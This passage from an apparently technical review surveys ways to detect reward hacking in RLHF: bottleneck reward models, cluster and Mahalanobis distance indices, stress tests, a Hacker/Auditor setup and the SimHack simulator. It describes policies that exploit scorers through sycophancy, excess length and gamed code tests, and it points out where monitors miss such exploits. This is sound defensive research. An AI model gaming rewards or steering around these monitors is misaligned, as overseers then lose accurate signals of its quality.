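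$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(g(z_c)-g(z_r)\bigr) + \beta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z|x_c)\,\|\,N(0,I)\bigr) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z|x_r)\,\|\,N(0,I)\bigr)\right]$$

where $N(0,I)$ is a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A number in $z$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response has no penalty and says nothing about the response. With mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, its penalty is about $2.3\beta$. The network therefore retains a detail only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to pay for itself.

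To monitor a policy, Miao and colleagues compute $z$ for its responses and for those of the starting model, then group the policy's responses with a standard clustering algorithm, DBSCAN. Their Cluster Separation Index is

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in cluster $i$ and $d_i$ is the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting model. Suppose 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5. The index is 50. If ten of them then move to a separate cluster at a distance of 20, it rises to 45 + 200 = 245. Because the index is a sum, it also doubles if someone samples twice as many responses, so the sample size must stay fixed. DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of every cluster, so a rare exploit may not register unless the implementation counts such points separately.

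In a test with a 7-billion-parameter policy and Anthropic's helpfulness data, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of training against an ordinary reward model, then stayed high. It remained much lower when the policy trained against the bottleneck model. GPT-4 preferred responses from the policy with the lower index in 54.5% of comparisons and from the one with the higher index in 12.0%, with ties in the rest.

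The index measures how far away the outliers in $z$ are, so its jump had to coincide with their appearance in the plots. The evidence that these outliers are bad responses comes from GPT-4, which checked for excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the responses it flagged lay far from the starting model's. This shows that the method can detect known kinds of failure when the responses are also outliers. A usable alarm would also need a cutoff and a count of false alarms in runs where quality kept improving, because a policy that learns a useful new format may also form a distant cluster.

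Exploits that the starting model already used are easy to miss. If 5% of its responses flatter the user and training raises this to 60%, each new flattering response still has a close neighbour among the old ones, so the index barely changes. Comparing the average positions of the old and new responses would reveal the shift, but harmless changes in style would also move the average.

The method needs no labelled exploits, and the bottleneck model can monitor a policy that trains on a different scorer. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the hidden states of ordinary reward models are only weakly connected to bad responses, so developers generally have to train the bottleneck model as well. They acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires extra computation on a test set.

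A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), uses the Mahalanobis distance instead, which takes into account how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of $z$ for the starting model's responses. If $z$ has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another across these responses, a point one unit from the mean has a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The follow-up reports substantially larger distances for reward-hacked responses than for trained policies' normal responses, which stayed close to the starting distribution.

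The cutoff for this distance depends on how many numbers $z$ contains. If the starting responses are normally distributed and $z$ has two numbers, a cutoff of 3.0 flags 1% of them. With 100 numbers, the same cutoff would flag nearly all of them, and flagging 1% requires a cutoff of about 11.7. Real hidden states rarely follow a normal distribution this closely, so choosing the cutoff from a separate sample of the starting model's responses is safer. The follow-up also uses the outliers to regularize training. This may prevent some exploits, but it makes the distance a less reliable warning sign because the policy learns to keep it small.

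### Hidden states of the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) compared the policy's own hidden states with preference labels and scores. Two responses with the same label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and this gap widened in deeper layers. Responses with more similar hidden states also had closer scores. The policy's hidden states therefore contain information related to preferences, but these comparisons do not test whether they reveal exploits. That test would require responses with high scores and low true quality.

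Huang and colleagues use the hidden states to update the reward model rather than to warn of a problem. A small added module combines them with the reward model's hidden state. After each round of policy training, they train the module and the reward head on new preference pairs, with the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In runs with two different policies, accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one and 78.6% with the other.

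The labels on the new pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so they add no new judgements of quality. If an exploit already has the highest score, the update strengthens the error. Updating the reward model also makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because a change in either the policy or the reward model can raise the average score. Rescoring a fixed set of old responses after each update would separate the two effects.

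### Perturbing responses and training an attacker

An evaluator stress test looks for what earned a response its high score, which an unusual hidden state doesn't show. It repeats the earlier rewriting tests for shortcuts while the policy trains. Suppose training raises the average score from 1 to 4, and removing lists and bold text lowers the score by 0.2 points before training and 2.2 points after. Without the formatting, the score rises only from 0.8 to 1.8, so 2 of the 3 points gained depend on formatting.

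The test flags a detection when this dependence grows beyond a preset limit. It needs no labelled exploits, but like the earlier tests, it covers only the features that someone chose to perturb. It can raise a false alarm if the new layout actually helps readers.

Beigi and colleagues instead train one policy, the Hacker, to search for exploits in a frozen reward model, and a small classifier, the Auditor, to recognize them. The Auditor takes the reward model's hidden state $h$ as input and outputs a probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a multiple of $\log A$, which favors high-scoring responses that the Auditor accepts. As the Hacker improves, they train the Auditor on the Hacker's new responses and on stored older ones that were hard to detect.

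Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so a filter decides which ones serve as examples of exploits. It compares the Hacker's response, with hidden state $h_a$ and score $s_a$, to the chosen and rejected responses for the same prompt:

$$C = \frac{(h_c-h_r)\cdot(h_a-h_r)}{\|h_c-h_r\|\,\|h_a-h_r\|}, \qquad G = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_a-s_c}{|s_c-s_r|}\right), \qquad S = (1-C)\,G$$

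$G$ measures how far the Hacker's score exceeds the chosen response's. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. If the rejected, chosen and Hacker responses score 0, 1 and 3, then $G = 2$. The filter value is then 1.6 if $C = 0.2$, which suggests an exploit, but only 0.2 if $C = 0.9$.

The filter can be wrong. If the chosen response was more polite than the rejected one and the Hacker's response is more accurate than both, $C$ may be low even though the Hacker's response is the best of the three. This did little harm on the tasks tested, which were sycophancy, length and gaming of code tests. Auditors trained with the filter had an average AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the chance that a random good response gets a higher $A$ than a random exploit. Selecting the exploits with the true task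 measures gave 0.80, and using no filter gave 0.74.

At the settings that worked best in training, the Auditor had these error rates:

| Exploit | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Excessive length | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Gaming code tests | 5.6% | 5.2% |

These error rates and the AUC can't come from the same test. For sycophancy, 93.2% of good responses fall on one side of the cutoff and 91.4% of exploits fall on the other, so at least 85% (0.932 × 0.914) of random pairs of a good response and an exploit are in the right order. The minimum is 89% for each of the other two exploits, yet the reported average AUC is 82%. The error rates presumably come from an easier set of responses.

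Even with those rates, most early alarms would be false because exploits would still be rare. If 1% of responses are sycophantic exploits, only 12% of the flagged responses are exploits. The share of responses flagged is more useful than any single flag, since it would rise from about 7.6% to about 24% if exploits grew from 1% to 20% of responses.

Detection got much worse when the type of exploit changed. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When it was trained on code gaming and tested on either of these, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on all the known exploits doesn't solve this, because the next one may be as different from them as code gaming is from sycophancy. The method also requires access to the reward model's hidden states, and task measures to check that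 the examples of good responses are good.

Beigi and colleagues then multiply each score by $A^\gamma$ during ordinary policy training, usually with $\gamma = 2$. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this lowered sycophancy from 67.6% to 36.4% and code gaming from 56.9% to 18.4%, though code gaming had been only 3.8% before training. The multiplication works only for positive scores, because it raises negative ones. For example, a suspicious response with a score of −4 and $A = 0.1$ would get −0.04, a large improvement. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so developers need to shift them to be positive first.

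### Predicting hacking before the run

The signals described so far require a policy that is already training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses smaller runs to predict when reward hacking will take over a larger one. Its rewards come from rules rather than a learned reward model. A policy writing solutions to programming problems earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either a full set of tests or a weaker check with a known loophole. In one version of the task, the policy can write its own test function and pass that.

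Programs label each response as correct, a hack or neither. The simulator stores the probabilities of these outcomes for every prompt. At each step, it draws outcomes for the prompts in the next batch and raises the probability of those that earned more reward than the average for their prompt. The update also changes the probabilities on other prompts, by amounts learned from the smaller runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a distribution for the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks.

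In their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in learning rate, prompt order and number of responses per prompt. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which mainly shows how much the onset varies between runs of the same recipe.

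One recipe had an error of exactly zero under both methods. This would happen if hacking never reached half of the responses, because the last training step counts as the onset in such runs. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still about half that of the real runs.

The initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset, so measuring that rate before training is not enough to predict the onset. More responses per prompt could bring the onset forward, probably because the policy is more likely to discover a rare hack. Putting easy prompts first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Four hand-designed prompt orders, selected with the simulator, delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orders.

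The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and each large run about 49, so the simulator appears to save computation from the third recipe on. But it also needs the large model's initial probabilities, which Deng and colleagues estimated from about a million responses (1,024 to each of 992 prompts). An average large run at the default settings generates about 50,000. Sampling without training takes less computation per response, but estimating the probabilities could still take more than the simulator saves unless the developer compares many recipes.

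A bigger obstacle for learned reward models is that the simulator needs a label for every response in the small runs, which must use the same pool of prompts. Running more tests provides these labels for programming problems, but a developer who could label every exploit of a learned helpfulness score would already have most of what an independent score provides.

### Cost, labels and new exploits

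| Signal | Main cost | Labelled exploits | When the exploit is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Training and running four or five scorers | Not needed | Detectable if the scorers make different errors |
| Distance in a bottleneck model | One extra scorer and regular samples from the policy | Needed only to test the cutoff | Detectable if the responses look unlike the starting model's |
| Stress test | Rewriting and rescoring responses | Not needed, but someone must choose the perturbations | Missed unless a perturbation affects it |
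| Auditor | An additional reinforcement-learning run | Generated by the Hacker, with task measures to check good examples | Near chance if it is very different from the training exploits |
| *SimHack* | Several small runs and many initial samples | Needed for every response in the small runs | No prediction |

Disagreement among the ensemble's scorers and distance from the starting model are the best measures for detecting exploits that nobody has described, because neither requires a list of features or a set of examples. Both also take little enough compute to run on a few hundred responses at every checkpoint. But they can both miss the same exploit. If the starting model sometimes flattered users, and every scorer in the ensemble overrates flattery, a policy can learn to flatter constantly without either measure reaching a warning level. A stress test that rewrites responses to remove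 the flattery would detect this, but only if someone had thought to include it.
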